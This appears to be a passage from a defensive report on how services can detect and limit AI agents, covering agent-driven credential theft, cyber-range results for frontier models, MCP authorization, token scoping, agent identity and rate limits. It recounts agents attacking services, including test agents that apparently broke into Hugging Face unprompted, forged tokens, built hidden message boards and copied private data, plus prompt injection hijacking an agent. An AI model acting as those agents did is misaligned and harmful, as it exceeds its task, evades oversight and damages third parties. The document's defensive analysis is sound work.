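Attackers can also use agents to steal credentials. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers using ARTEX to search GitHub for OAuth application secrets, the credentials an application uses to prove its identity. Their agents then used the compromised applications to act inside organizations that had trusted those applications. A service would receive roughly what Salesforce received in 2025, requests from a known application with valid credentials, although in this case an agent was making them.

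The pure cases are easier to tell apart. The table shows what a service would typically see in each, judging by these incidents and how the attacks work.

| | Agent misled by injected text | Stolen agent token | Attacker's own agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | A genuine customer's | A genuine customer's | New, stolen or none |
| Network address | The customer's usual one | Probably unfamiliar | Unfamiliar, and may change |
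| Requests | Permitted, but odd for this customer | Permitted, often in bulk | Many failures, quickly revised |
| Who else can stop it | The agent's owner | The owner, or the maker of the application | Perhaps the model's developer |

The network address is probably the best clue for telling a misled agent from a stolen token, because a misled agent still runs where its owner put it. The clue is far from conclusive, since many agents run on rented cloud machines whose addresses change, and a thief can rent a machine from the same company.

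The FBI's December warning lists three common signs of an agent-run attack: fast decisions, rapid changes to failed requests, and the use of credentials the attacker has just found. These signs fit an attacker's own agent, which has to look for a way in. They are much less useful against a hijacked agent, whose requests may never fail because it already has permission. The FBI says that stolen API tokens "blend into normal business operations". The signs also can't be used to tell whether a person is directing the attack, since OpenAI's agents behaved in much the same way in July when nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

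Some ARTEX traffic contains the tool's name, and other attack traffic is labeled as an authorized security scan. Because the caller writes these labels, service operators can treat a suspicious label as a warning but can't take an innocent one as evidence that the traffic is safe.

Attackers' own agents are currently noisy, and the NCSC considers them easy to detect, but it warns that future frameworks may be built for stealth. Detection is also of limited help if nobody can respond in time. Roth points out that an alert may arrive in seconds while the decision to take a system offline takes an hour. The FBI therefore recommends that organizations cancel compromised credentials and isolate affected systems automatically, and have staff review the decision afterwards.

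Automatically cancelling an agent's connection suits both kinds of attack, because the service can act before it knows whether the agent belongs to the attacker or to a customer. The service loses nothing by cutting off an attacker's agent. A customer whose agent was hijacked loses a connection they can restore, which is much less harmful than a closed account or a stolen database. The service then has to contact the customer, preferably by telephone, because the hijacked agent may be reading their email.

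## What cyber tests show about agents' ability to break into services

How quickly a service has to cut off an attacking agent depends on how far the agent can get in the meantime. Testers estimate how far agents can get by telling them to attack practice targets, which may be single programs with a weakness or simulated networks that take many steps to cross. The best models improved greatly on both during 2026. Their scores are hard to translate into the risk to a real service, because practice targets differ from real ones in important ways.

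### Single weaknesses and whole networks

In a single-weakness benchmark, each task gives the agent one program or website and one flaw to exploit. Some benchmarks describe the flaw, and others require the agent to find it. Software checks for proof of success, such as the hidden text in a capture-the-flag task. Testers can run hundreds of these tasks cheaply and compare many models.

These benchmarks quickly become too easy for the best models. In February, AISI estimated that the length of the tasks models could complete, measured by how long a human expert would take, was doubling every 4.7 months. Two newer models then exceeded that trend, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* AISI now has to limit how much text a model can process on each task, because otherwise the best models succeed too often for it to make an estimate.

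A model may also score well partly because it learned about the tested weaknesses in training. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a benchmark called ExploitBench, but noze's *GPT-6 Astra* notes that it scored 39% on a version with weaknesses from the previous three months. The lower score could also be because the newer weaknesses are harder. The model scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, the test OpenAI's agents were taking in July, though some ExploitGym tasks may be impossible.

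A cyber range tests whether an agent can combine its skills. The agent starts at one point in a simulated network and has to steal credentials, move between machines and reach a protected target. It has to plan and recover when a step fails. Ranges take months to build. Testers often run each model only about ten times, so a difference of one or two successes means little.

### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

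AISI's range The Last Ones imitates a small, weakly defended company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The Decoder reports that the agent starts with no credentials. However, it is already inside the network, so the range doesn't test whether an agent can get in from outside.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish this range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It failed to finish Cooling Tower, a range that involves industrial equipment. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished both ranges, so versions of a model with the same name can differ considerably in how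 dangerous they are.

AISI spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. Britain's NCSC helped review its security design. Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, and nobody planted an attack route in it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that both these OpenAI models compromised it in every completed run.

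| Range | Results published | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
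| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6 Astra has only 11 runs because an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Its median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 in model use, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

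The agents' goal was to gain administrator control of the network's research section, and AISI gave them no guidance on how to do it. They formed theories about the defences, ran experiments and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges, and it is the best reason to think the agents did more than recall published flaws.

However, the agents had a better starting position than AISI intended. A misconfigured router let them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The result is therefore strong evidence about what an agent can do once inside a network, but weaker evidence that it could break in.

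Zero Energy also had no cloud services, although most organizations now depend on them. One Windows security feature was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked updates from September onwards. These gaps probably made the attack easier. But the range also lacked real users to trick and forgotten old systems, both of which often help attackers in real networks. AISI thinks a bigger budget, a better harness or a human guide could improve the agents' results.

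Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is more reassuring about one of the same models. It reports that the model succeeded in every simulated network attack on average, but not against "fully hardened targets". AISI also calls Zero Energy hardened, so the two testers seem to use the word differently. Irregular's finding is a good reason not to assume that GPT-6 Astra can break into anything, but it offers little reassurance about services whose defences are good but not fully hardened.

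### Reaching another customer's data

A service that holds many customers' records is also at risk from authorization flaws, in which it identifies the caller but fails to check what that caller may see. *ABSENTIA* (2026), which presents a tool for finding these flaws, gives the example of a web application that returns an invoice without checking whether it belongs to the caller. The request looks ordinary and nothing crashes, so an agent can recognize the mistake only if it works out who should be allowed to do what.

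*Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 132 real flaws that depended on an application's own rules, many of them about permissions. One flaw let an ordinary user create an access token with an administrator's authority. The researchers removed the software's name and other clues so that agents could not just recall a published report. Each agent had 20 minutes and $5 per attempt. In one attempt it had only the running application, and in another it also had the source code.

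The best of the six agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, found 19.7% of the 132 flaws without the source code and 26.5% with it. Together, the six agents found 63. They failed most often because they could not work out the rule the application was supposed to enforce. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (2026) found a similar weakness in a separate set of 30 unpublished web challenges, where failures clustered partly around flaws in an application's logic.

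These scores probably understate the danger to a service that runs well-known software. When Yang and colleagues restored the software's identity for 20 of the flaws, the success rate rose from 21% to 41%. A real attacker would usually know what software a target runs, or could find out. The benchmark also counted only the flaw the researchers had chosen. One agent failed even though it reported four genuine defects in an application, one of which an attacker might have been able to use.

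More time and money made little difference. The researchers took ten flaws that none of the six agents had found, allowed an hour and $50 per attempt, and added GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra to the test. Only 8 of 160 planned attempts succeeded. But OpenAI's safeguards blocked all 20 of GPT-6 Astra's attempts, so the experiment doesn't show how well the strongest model would have done.

Agents did better in a test on AISI's own cloud platform. Its engineers ran agents against a staging copy with the same defences as the real platform but no real data. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how one model combined five steps to reach other users' data, for less than £150 in model use. Nobody had planted the flaw, and the engineers thought routine review would probably have missed it. They have since fixed it.

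Of these tests, this one is the closest to an attack on a working service, although the agents started with an ordinary researcher's access, which let them run commands on a machine inside the platform. A customer calling an API normally has much less access, so the test is more relevant to services that let customers run their own code, as Hugging Face and Modal do.

### Tool servers as targets

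Research on tool servers covers the servers' weaknesses much more than agents' skill at attacking them. *Exposed by Design* (2026) surveyed MCP servers on the open internet and found that 91.8% of those it tested had no OAuth layer to authenticate callers. It also found 687 tools that could run commands on the server with no access controls, so an agent would need very little skill to misuse them.

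Some of the servers may have been experiments with nothing worth stealing. About 42% of the confirmed servers disappeared between measurements roughly three days apart, which would be unusual for servers run by established businesses. An attacker could still use an abandoned experiment as a relay.

*VIPER-MCP* (2026) comes closer to testing an attack. Its automated system searches a tool server's code for places where a caller's input can reach a dangerous operation, then confirms the flaw by writing a prompt that leads an agent to call the tool in a harmful way. The agent doesn't have to be good at hacking, because the prompt's author has already found the flaw. Scores for hacking skill therefore measure only part of the risk from hijacked agents.

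### When somebody is defending

AISI's first ranges had no active defenders, and agents weren't penalized for setting off alerts. Zero Energy added automated protection on its machines, but still had no security team or AI system to respond to an intrusion. An agent that takes 15 hours to cross an unwatched network might be stopped before it finishes in a real one.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) compares attacks on the same cyber ranges with and without AI defenders. Without a defender, the attacking agents achieved 41–100% of their objectives, depending on the range. With a defender, they achieved 0–55%. In a military exercise, adding a defender reduced the number of machines the attackers took from all 16 to none. On a company network, a defender slowed the attackers to about a third of their undefended pace and cut the number of machines they took by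 45%.

Those results are encouraging, but the defenders had unusual freedom. In one setup, a single defending agent fully controlled every machine in the network, which few companies would allow. The defenders also fixed weaknesses while they watched for intruders, so it's unclear how much of the benefit came from detection and how much from repairs. Some of the researchers work for security companies. The attackers in the experiment were also weaker than the models that later beat Zero Energy.

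On the company network, a smaller defending model noticed the attacker ten times faster than a leading model did, but the attacker still took over 11 of 13 machines, the same number as when there was no defender. The smaller model had failed to replace stolen credentials and had locked itself out.

Few tests measure how noticeable agents are. In AISI's cloud exercise, a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity. A more advanced system flagged some of it, including unexpected traffic and repeated attempts to assume credentials. AISI does not say how many alerts there were or whether they would have come in time to stop the theft.

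Irregular tested evasion separately, and GPT-6 Astra scored 52%, almost the same as the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. On finding and exploiting weaknesses, Astra scored 100% and Sol scored 85%. At least between these two models, skill at breaking in seems to have improved more than skill at hiding.

Real organizations do not always have the defenders that the ranges lack. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes a test in which CISA specialists gained deep access to the networks of two critical infrastructure organizations. Only one organization's security team detected and contained the initial intrusion. If a critical infrastructure operator can miss an attack like this, a small company with nobody on duty at night may resemble Zero Energy.

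### From test scores to real attacks

AISI ran Zero Energy with the models' cyber safeguards off, so the result shows what the models could do for someone who got past them. Getting past them may not be easy. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can keep rewording a request.

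In its review of the evidence on Claude Mythos, the research group Epoch AI cites sceptics who argue that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several cyber benchmarks, yet launched without causing a catastrophe. This is a fair objection to treating a score as a forecast of harm, because criminals also need a reason to attack and a way to profit, which benchmarks don't measure.

But a model that scores low on these tests may still be able to break into real services. Claude Opus 4.6 did not finish The Last Ones, but an early version of it had already broken into a stranger's machine in January. Some of the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt at Zero Energy. Several of the real attacks relied on exposed credentials, weak passwords or pages with no login, which models could exploit well before they could cross a hardened network.

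For most services, the basic weaknesses are more urgent than the ones that only GPT-6.2 Astra can find. The same agents can help find both. AISI's whole cloud exercise used less than £1,000 of model time, but the greater demand was on engineers' time. Experienced engineers spent more time sorting through reports from agents that only read the source code than on any other method, because so many of those reports were exaggerated. Agents that had to carry out the attack gave the engineers much clearer evidence of what to fix.

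## Identifying an agent and limiting what it may do

In 2026, agents got into several services through exposed keys, weak passwords and pages with no login. How much harm they could do next depended heavily on the permissions that came with that access. Authorization is the defence that sets those permissions.

Ideally, a service could identify four things about every call: the program making it, the person the program is acting for, what that person has allowed, and the task the call belongs to. In practice, it can identify some of these much better than others.

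| What the service needs to know | What it has to go on | How reliable this is |
|---|---|---|
| Which program is calling | The identity the client registered | Weak, since another program may be able to borrow it |
| For which person | The account that the token belongs to | Good, unless somebody has stolen the token |
| With what permission | The token's scope and the service's own rules | Good, if the service checks them on every call |
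| For what task | The calls themselves | Poor |

The gap in the last row matters most for agents, because an agent may use the same token to do something different every hour. A conventional program does the same few things every day, so its permissions nearly match its task.

### How an agent borrows its user's access

MCP's authorization rules are based on OAuth, the scheme that connected the Drift chat agent to Salesforce. Unlike a password, an OAuth token can be limited to some of the user's rights, and the user can cancel it separately.

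OAuth separates the service that holds the data from the authorization server, which checks the user's login and issues tokens. One company may run both. When the product manager's agent first connects to the bug tracker, the process goes roughly like this.

1. The client calls the tool server without a token. The server refuses, and its reply tells the client where to find the authorization server and, ideally, which scopes to ask for.
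2. The client opens the manager's browser at the authorization server and names the tool server and the scopes it wants.
3. The manager logs in and approves the request.
4. The authorization server sends the client a one-time code through the browser.
5. The client exchanges the code for an access token and proves that it is the program that began the request. It may also receive a refresh token.
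6. The client attaches the access token to every call.

MCP uses bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. A valid token therefore shows that the manager once approved this access, but not that the manager's agent is making the call or that the agent is still doing what the manager intended.

### What MCP's current rules require

The current version of MCP is dated 28 July 2026, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes it as the fifth release. In June 2025, MCP's authorization rules began requiring clients to name the server that a token is for (Model Context Protocol, 2025), and in November they began letting servers ask for consent a little at a time (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The latest version brings the rules closer to the way companies already use OAuth, according to the project (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

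The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) limits each token to one server. The client names that server when it asks for consent and again when it collects the token, and the server must reject any token issued for another server. If the manager's agent also connects to a malicious travel-booking server, that server receives its own token, but the bug tracker would reject it. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), this protection depends on the authorization server being able to tie a token to one destination.

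MCP also forbids a tool server to pass on the token it receives. Many tool servers are thin layers over another service, and the easy way to build one is to forward the user's token to that service. The tool server must instead get a separate token for the underlying service. MCP's *Security Best Practices* gives several reasons. The underlying service may apply rate limits or monitoring that depend on knowing who the token was for. Its logs may attribute requests to the wrong program, which makes an attack harder to investigate. A thief with a stolen token could also use the tool server as a relay for taking data out.

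*ADR-005*, a design record for an open-source server that connects agents to the file-storage program Nextcloud, describes the server's forwarding of tokens as a critical vulnerability. In the planned repair, the default mode uses tokens that are valid at both the tool server and Nextcloud, and an optional mode exchanges the first token for a second. The optional mode looks safer, because someone who stole a token from the default mode could presumably use it in either place.

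The remaining rules concern scopes, the permissions a client requests. A client should request only the scopes it needs and ask for more when a call requires them, a process known in MCP as step-up authorization. If the manager later wants the agent to close a bug report, the server refuses the first attempt and identifies the missing scope, and the client asks the manager to approve it. The Agentic AI Foundation argues that agents need this more than ordinary applications do because their tasks can run for a long time and require privileges that nobody foresaw at the start.

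That is a good argument for step-up, but permissions can accumulate. MCP clients are supposed to request their earlier scopes again along with the new one, so that they don't lose access they still need. An agent that had to delete one file on Monday may therefore still be able to delete files on Friday, unless someone revokes the permission.

Consent is also a weaker check than it looks, because the manager sees a program's name and a list of permissions but not the reason for the request. A hijacked agent could trigger the same screen as one that hasn't been hijacked. If the agent is working overnight on its own behalf, there may be no one to ask. MCP lets such a client either attempt the step-up or abandon the request.

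Much of the design is left to developers:

- Authorization as a whole is optional. Servers that run on the user's own machine and talk to the client directly don't follow these rules at all and take their credentials from their surroundings.
- Authorization servers "should" issue short-lived tokens, but MCP sets no maximum lifetime.
- The developer decides what the scopes are and which calls each one permits.
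- If a server doesn't say which scopes a call needs, the client asks for every scope on the server's published list. A developer who publishes everything will therefore tend to hand everything to every agent.

The Model Context Protocol lists this last habit among its common mistakes, along with catch-all scopes such as "full-access". It also warns that a server should not rely on the scope in a token without further checks. The API of Aikido's simulated gym had a flaw of this kind, which let members cancel one another's reservations.

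### When a server lends out its own authority

A tool server, like a hijacked agent, can be a confused deputy. It usually holds its own credential for the database or service behind it. If it uses that credential for anyone who calls it, every caller gains the server's authority.

The Model Context Protocol describes an attack that doesn't require stealing the server's credential. A tool server may be registered with another company's service as a single application, even if many different clients use it. Once a user has approved that application, the other company may stop asking for approval. An attacker who registers a new client with the tool server and gets the user to follow a link can then use the earlier approval. To prevent this, the tool server must keep its own record of which clients each user has approved and ask the user about each new one.

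A simpler version seems to be common. In *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied what they call caller identity confusion, in which a server gets authorization during one legitimate interaction and then applies it to calls from anyone else. They collected code from 6,137 MCP servers, 2,421 in Python and the rest in JavaScript or TypeScript. Most were small projects with at most 50 GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity.

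The researchers built a program to analyse this code. It found the point where a tool call starts to run, followed the code from there to any sensitive operation, such as reading a file or running a command, and looked along that path for an authorization check that applied to the caller. When a check's effect was unclear, the program ran the server and made test calls to see whether they succeeded.

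It judged 2,846 servers insecure, or 46.4%. Adding up the researchers' breakdown by popularity gives the following counts.

| Weakness | Servers |
|---|---|
| No authorization check | 1,279 |
| One check, whose result the server stores and reuses | 242 |
| Checks during calls that rely on shared state or are inconsistent | 1,639 |

The counts add up to more than 2,846, presumably because a server with several tools can have more than one weakness. The breakdown covers only about 5,400 servers. If the program failed to classify the others, the rate among the servers it did classify is closer to 53%.

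The true figure could be lower. When the researchers tested their program on 100 projects, it detected 92.3% of the authorization in Python projects and 90.1% in the others. If it missed a real check, it could make a secure server look insecure. More importantly, an attacker has to be able to reach the server. If a server runs on one person's laptop and only that person's agent can call it, reusing the authorization does no harm. The study therefore measures how many servers would fail to tell callers apart if they had several, and is weaker evidence of how many an outsider could attack today.

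Popular projects were no better. Of roughly 66 servers with more than 1,000 stars, the program classified only 23 as secure. Huang and colleagues separately examined 87 MCP-related projects of that popularity and found eight with authentication problems that could let an attacker run commands remotely. That is worrying for widely used software, but it also suggests that many of the weaknesses in the larger count are much less serious.

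Some of the worst cases were servers that log in once with a powerful credential, such as one for a company's Slack messages or Amazon cloud account, and then act for any program that can call them. Slack would receive only valid requests from a known account.

Huang and colleagues blame the way developers build servers rather than MCP itself, which is mostly fair. A server that follows the authorization rules must verify every request, so it should at least know whose token it has received. But it can verify the token correctly and then fetch the data with its own credential, which has full access. Rules about tokens can't prevent this, so the server must also check what each caller is allowed to see.

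### One folder, two tokens

A small example shows the value of a narrow token. A charity keeps its files with an online storage service. Every Monday, an agent reads the folder of volunteers' weekly reports and writes a one-page summary. The agent needs to read about 20 documents, and the job takes ten minutes.

The quickest way to connect an agent to a storage service is to approve every permission the service offers. The agent's token then lets it read, change, delete and share any file in the account for a year. A more careful administrator gives the agent a token that only lets it read files in the folder it needs and expires after 15 minutes, which works equally well for routine tasks.

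Now suppose that one of the reports contains a prompt injection and the agent turns hostile.

| What the hostile agent could try | Broad token, one year | Narrow token, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the volunteers' reports | Yes | Yes |
| Read payroll and donor records | Yes | No |
| Change or delete files | Yes | No |
| Make files public through a sharing link | Yes | No |
| Give the token to someone who uses it next month | Yes | No |

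The narrow token removes most of the danger, but not the danger in the first row. The agent has to read the reports to do its job, so a hostile agent could leak them through any other service it can reach. If the reports contain volunteers' addresses, leaking them would still be a serious breach.

The token's short lifetime mainly protects the charity against a thief who takes the token elsewhere. It protects less against the agent itself, because the harness may renew the token whenever it expires. To limit the agent as well, the charity would have to let the harness obtain a token only on Monday mornings, or require somebody to approve each renewal.

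The administrator may find that the storage service doesn't offer a token limited to one folder. Scopes often specify only a kind of action, such as reading files, and apply to the whole account. The service can still use its own rules to restrict access to one folder, or the charity can create a separate account that contains only the reports. Both take more work than clicking "approve", which is probably why broad tokens are so common.

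### Permissions in the July attack

OpenAI and Hugging Face both had credentials like the charity's broad token in July 2026, and the agents found them.

Many of OpenAI's test runs shared one credential for Artifactory, the package store. The credential let agents write files as well as download them, which made their first message board possible. Sharing it also made their actions harder to tell apart, because a credential used by hundreds of agents can't show which of them did what. OpenAI lists "insufficient attribution" of network activity among the risks its controls were supposed to address.

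Removing the shared credential did not stop the agents from building the second board, because they could do it with only the permissions they needed to install packages. If a store keeps a copy of whatever callers request, even a download request can leave something for the next caller to read. A developer who wants a truly read-only permission has to check what the software does when someone reads from it.

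At Hugging Face, the most damaging credential belonged to a connector, a program that gave staff access to the company's clusters. According to noze's summary of Hugging Face's timeline, somebody had mistakenly placed the connector's account in a group with full rights over a cluster, and several clusters shared the account. *The agent was cheating on a test*, by the security vendor Anzenna, adds that the agents used the credential to gain full control of two clusters, one within a second of the other.

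OpenAI describes the access that the agents first gained this way as read-only. Hugging Face can better judge what its own account could do, while OpenAI's report relies on what the agents did with that account, so both descriptions may be right. Either way, the agents used the credential to get from a few compromised workers to the systems that ran everything around those workers.

Other credentials also allowed more than their purpose required. According to noze, a key meant for automated software checks gave the agents access to 181 devices on Hugging Face's private network. OpenAI had the same problem a week later. Willison's notes on the company's talk at the Black Hat security conference describe agents exploiting service accounts (accounts that belong to programs instead of people) that had far too many permissions.

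Narrow permissions stopped some attempts. When the GPT-5.6 Sol agent used a worker machine's temporary credentials to ask for stored secrets, Hugging Face's systems refused. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the permissions would have stopped every agent. According to noze, agents also used a machine's credentials to request new tokens for other programs. A credential that can't read secrets directly isn't narrow if an agent can exchange it for one that can.

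Narrow permissions also didn't protect the data that the workers needed for their job. OpenAI reports that one GPT-5.6 agent used a worker's credential to copy some rows from a private dataset into a public one. The workers' job was to open users' datasets, so an agent that controlled a worker was in the same position as the hostile agent in the charity's folder.

Separate, limited credentials for each cluster would probably have made the July attack much smaller. The agents would have had to find another way into each cluster, and every attempt would have given someone another chance to notice. They might still have succeeded, since they had several days, hundreds of participants and a talent for finding new flaws. But the connector's rights came from an ordinary mistake that Hugging Face could have found by listing the accounts with full control, which takes far less work than finding zero-days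 before an attacker does.

### What permissions cannot stop

Limits on an agent's permissions are only as reliable as the software that enforces them. When agents exploited Artifactory's token-renewal flaw in June, they submitted a forged token with administrator rights, and Artifactory wrongly returned a valid one. The attack might still have worked if OpenAI had removed almost all of the original credential's permissions, as long as the credential allowed renewal.

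The first successful attack on Hugging Face's workers also needed very little permission. An agent uploaded a dataset, which is a normal use of the site, and exploited a flaw in how a worker opened the file. Removing the right to upload would have prevented the attack, but it would also have prevented everyone else from sharing datasets.

Tokens also give no protection once an attacker can make them. The agents found the key that Hugging Face used to sign its internal identity tokens, which let them issue their own. OpenAI says they used a forged token to download one of the private CyberGym files. Short token lifetimes don't help, because an attacker with the key can make a new token whenever the old one expires. The remedy is to keep signing keys where a compromised program can't read them, and to replace them quickly after a break-in.

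A stolen token is hard for a service to refuse because it is genuine, as Salesforce learned when attackers stole Drift's tokens. OAuth has optional extensions that tie a token to a cryptographic key held by the client, so that a copied token alone is useless. These would stop many thieves, but not an attacker who controls the client's machine and could have it use the key.

The hardest problem is that permitted actions can be combined to cause harm. In July, one of OpenAI's agents combined a public tool for testing web traffic with a public screenshot service to send requests it could not make directly, then read the replies from the screenshot. Permission checks at either service could not have detected the attack, because the agent used only functions that each service offers to everyone.

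A service can restrict combinations of actions within its own system. The bug tracker could let an agent read private reports or write to outsiders, but not do both with the same token, or it could require the manager's approval for the second action. This is somewhat inconvenient, and an agent that needs to answer customers about their bugs would run into the rule constantly. The rule also applies only within the service, so the tracker can't control what the agent sends by email.

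Some rules limit what can be done, no matter who asks. When the agents tried to use Hugging Face's automatic software checks, a policy on what those checks could run blocked their malicious build script, according to Anzenna. The policy worked even though the agents had valid credentials.

### Proving which agent is calling

Several groups want services to be able to tell which program is calling, the information missing from the first row of the opening table. A service might then give a well-known agent more freedom than an unknown one, and contact the right company when something goes wrong.

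In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the preferred way for a client to identify itself is to give the address of a web page that describes it. This shows that whoever published the description controls the page's domain, which works well for an agent that runs on its developer's servers. Many agents run on the user's own computer, where, as the MCP specification acknowledges, another program can give the real client's address as its own. The service would then receive the real client's description, and the user would see the real client's name on the consent screen. The specification advises authorization servers to show extra warnings in this situation, but a user who recognizes the name will probably approve.

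Signed web requests are harder to fake than an agent's name, which anyone can copy. The agent's operator publishes a public key, and the agent's software signs parts of each request with the matching private key. The service then uses the public key to check that the signature came from a holder of the private key. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published a general method for signing requests in 2024, and a proposal called Web Bot Auth applies it to bots and agents. OpenAI began signing requests from its ChatGPT agent in 2025, and Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, can check such signatures.

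A signature identifies the sender of a request but gives no information about the task. If someone hijacks an agent that signs its requests, the malicious requests will also carry valid signatures.

Companies also use workload identities, mainly inside their own networks. The platform that runs a program confirms the program's identity from where and how it is running, and gives it a short-lived credential. The open standard SPIFFE is one way to do this, and the large cloud providers have their own. The advantage is that nobody has to store a password or key in the program, where an agent might find it. Using these identities between companies is harder, because the service must also trust the other company's platform.

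In the July attack, agents took temporary machine credentials from Hugging Face's workers. These credentials were a form of workload identity, and any code on the machine could request them. The platform correctly identified the machine but could not detect that an intruder was using it. According to noze, Hugging Face has since blocked its programs from reaching the service that issues these credentials. Workload identities are still better than stored keys, provided that each program can get only its own.

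In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed a demonstration project on identity and authorization for software agents and asked for comments. The project would build on existing standards, including OAuth and SPIFFE. This seems sensible, since services can already check OAuth tokens and their operators have little reason to support a separate system for agents. However, the project would not require anyone to adopt the result.

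Large companies may move sooner for their own reasons. The latest MCP release made Enterprise-Managed Authorization an official extension, according to Descope, which sells login software. It lets a company's identity provider, the system that handles staff logins, control access that employees would otherwise approve one by one. An administrator could then cut off a misbehaving agent centrally. The extension is optional and covers only agents the company knows about.

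There are serious privacy objections to giving each person's agent its own permanent key. Every website the agent visited could recognize it, and websites that shared their records could track that person across the internet. An operator can avoid this by signing all its users' requests with the same key, so that a service learns only which product is calling. But this added privacy makes it harder for the service to find the person responsible for an attack, because it needs some other identifier, such as an account, to tell one bad user from millions of good ones.

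Identity schemes also give power to whoever decides which identities to accept. The Model Context Protocol suggests that an authorization server might accept only approved domains, check a domain's reputation or reject domains that are too new. A bank could reasonably do all of these. If most services did, a student's new, harmless agent might be shut out of much of the web, while the largest AI companies' agents got in without difficulty.

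The strongest objection to identifying agents is that an attacker doesn't have to take part. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face through a rented machine that belonged to somebody else, using other people's tokens. Even if OpenAI had signed every request that left its own network, the requests from that machine would not have carried its signature. In the UK institute's test, Claude Mythos 5 opened GitHub accounts under invented names. Human attackers who run their own agents also have good reason to look like ordinary customers.

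If a public website refused all callers that don't identify themselves, it would turn away its human visitors too, because ordinary web browsers don't sign their requests. A service can do this more easily for an API, where it can require every caller to register. For anything open to the public, it is more practical to give unidentified callers very little access at first, and to let them do more only once they have an account, a history or an operator the service can contact.

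## Rate limits and quotas for agents

A service can give an unidentified caller very little access by limiting how much the caller can do. Permissions determine whether a caller may read bug reports at all. A rate limit caps how many requests it can make in a given time, and a quota caps a total, such as the amount of data it can download in a day. These limits still apply when an attacker has a valid token with all the permissions the attack needs.

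### How a token bucket works

The token bucket is a common way to enforce a rate limit, and RapidDev's *How to rate-limit MCP tool calls* recommends it for tool servers. Its "tokens" are counters unrelated to access tokens, so it is clearer to call them units.

The bucket holds up to *b* units and gains *r* units a second until it is full. Each request uses one unit. If the bucket is empty, the service refuses the request.

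Suppose the bug tracker gives the product manager's agent a bucket of 10 units that gains 2 a second. The agent has been idle, so the bucket is full. The agent then sends 15 requests at once, and the tracker admits 10 and refuses 5. Three seconds later the bucket holds 6 units, enough for the 5 refused requests and one more. If the agent sends those six and then stops, the bucket is full again after five seconds.

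In any period of *t* seconds, the service admits at most *b* + *rt* requests, because the bucket starts with at most *b* units and gains at most *rt*. With a bucket of 10 units and a refill rate of 2 per second, the limit is 10 + 2 × 30 = 70 requests in 30 seconds, or 7,210 in an hour. The bucket's size matters most over a few seconds and has little effect over an hour, when refills account for 7,200 of the 7,210 requests.

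Some services use a simpler method. Splunk's *Beta feature* describes a limiter for the company's MCP server that counts the calls in each minute and starts again from zero in the next. Services can also combine a long-term limit with a short-term one. When GitHub (2020) raised the limit for some business customers' applications to 15,000 requests an hour, it kept secondary limits so that an application could not make all 15,000 in one minute.

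### What a limit can count

A service also has to decide whose requests count toward the same limit, and whether to count requests or something else. The table gives the main choices. GitHub's limit of 5,000 requests an hour comes from its *Deprecation notice* (2026), and its limit on cache entries comes from *GitHub Actions Cache Gets 200 Upload-Per-Minute Rate Limit* (Wang, 2026). The other examples are invented.

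| What the service counts | Example | What the limit mainly prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Requests with one access token | 100 a minute for the manager's agent | One runaway agent |
| Requests from one account | GitHub's 5,000 an hour for an ordinary user | One customer crowding out the rest |
| Requests from one operator | A total for all of a company's accounts | Many agents adding up to an overload |
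| One costly action | 200 new cache entries a minute in a GitHub repository | Overload of one part of the service |
| Data volume | 1,000 customer records exported a day | Theft in bulk |
| Spending | A monthly budget for paid tools | A ruinous bill |

A service can enforce several limits at once. Nexus Router, software that passes agents' calls on to tool servers, can require each call to stay within separate limits for the tool, the server, the caller's network address and the whole system. In the product's own example, a caller can make 100 standard queries a minute but only 5 bulk operations every five minutes.

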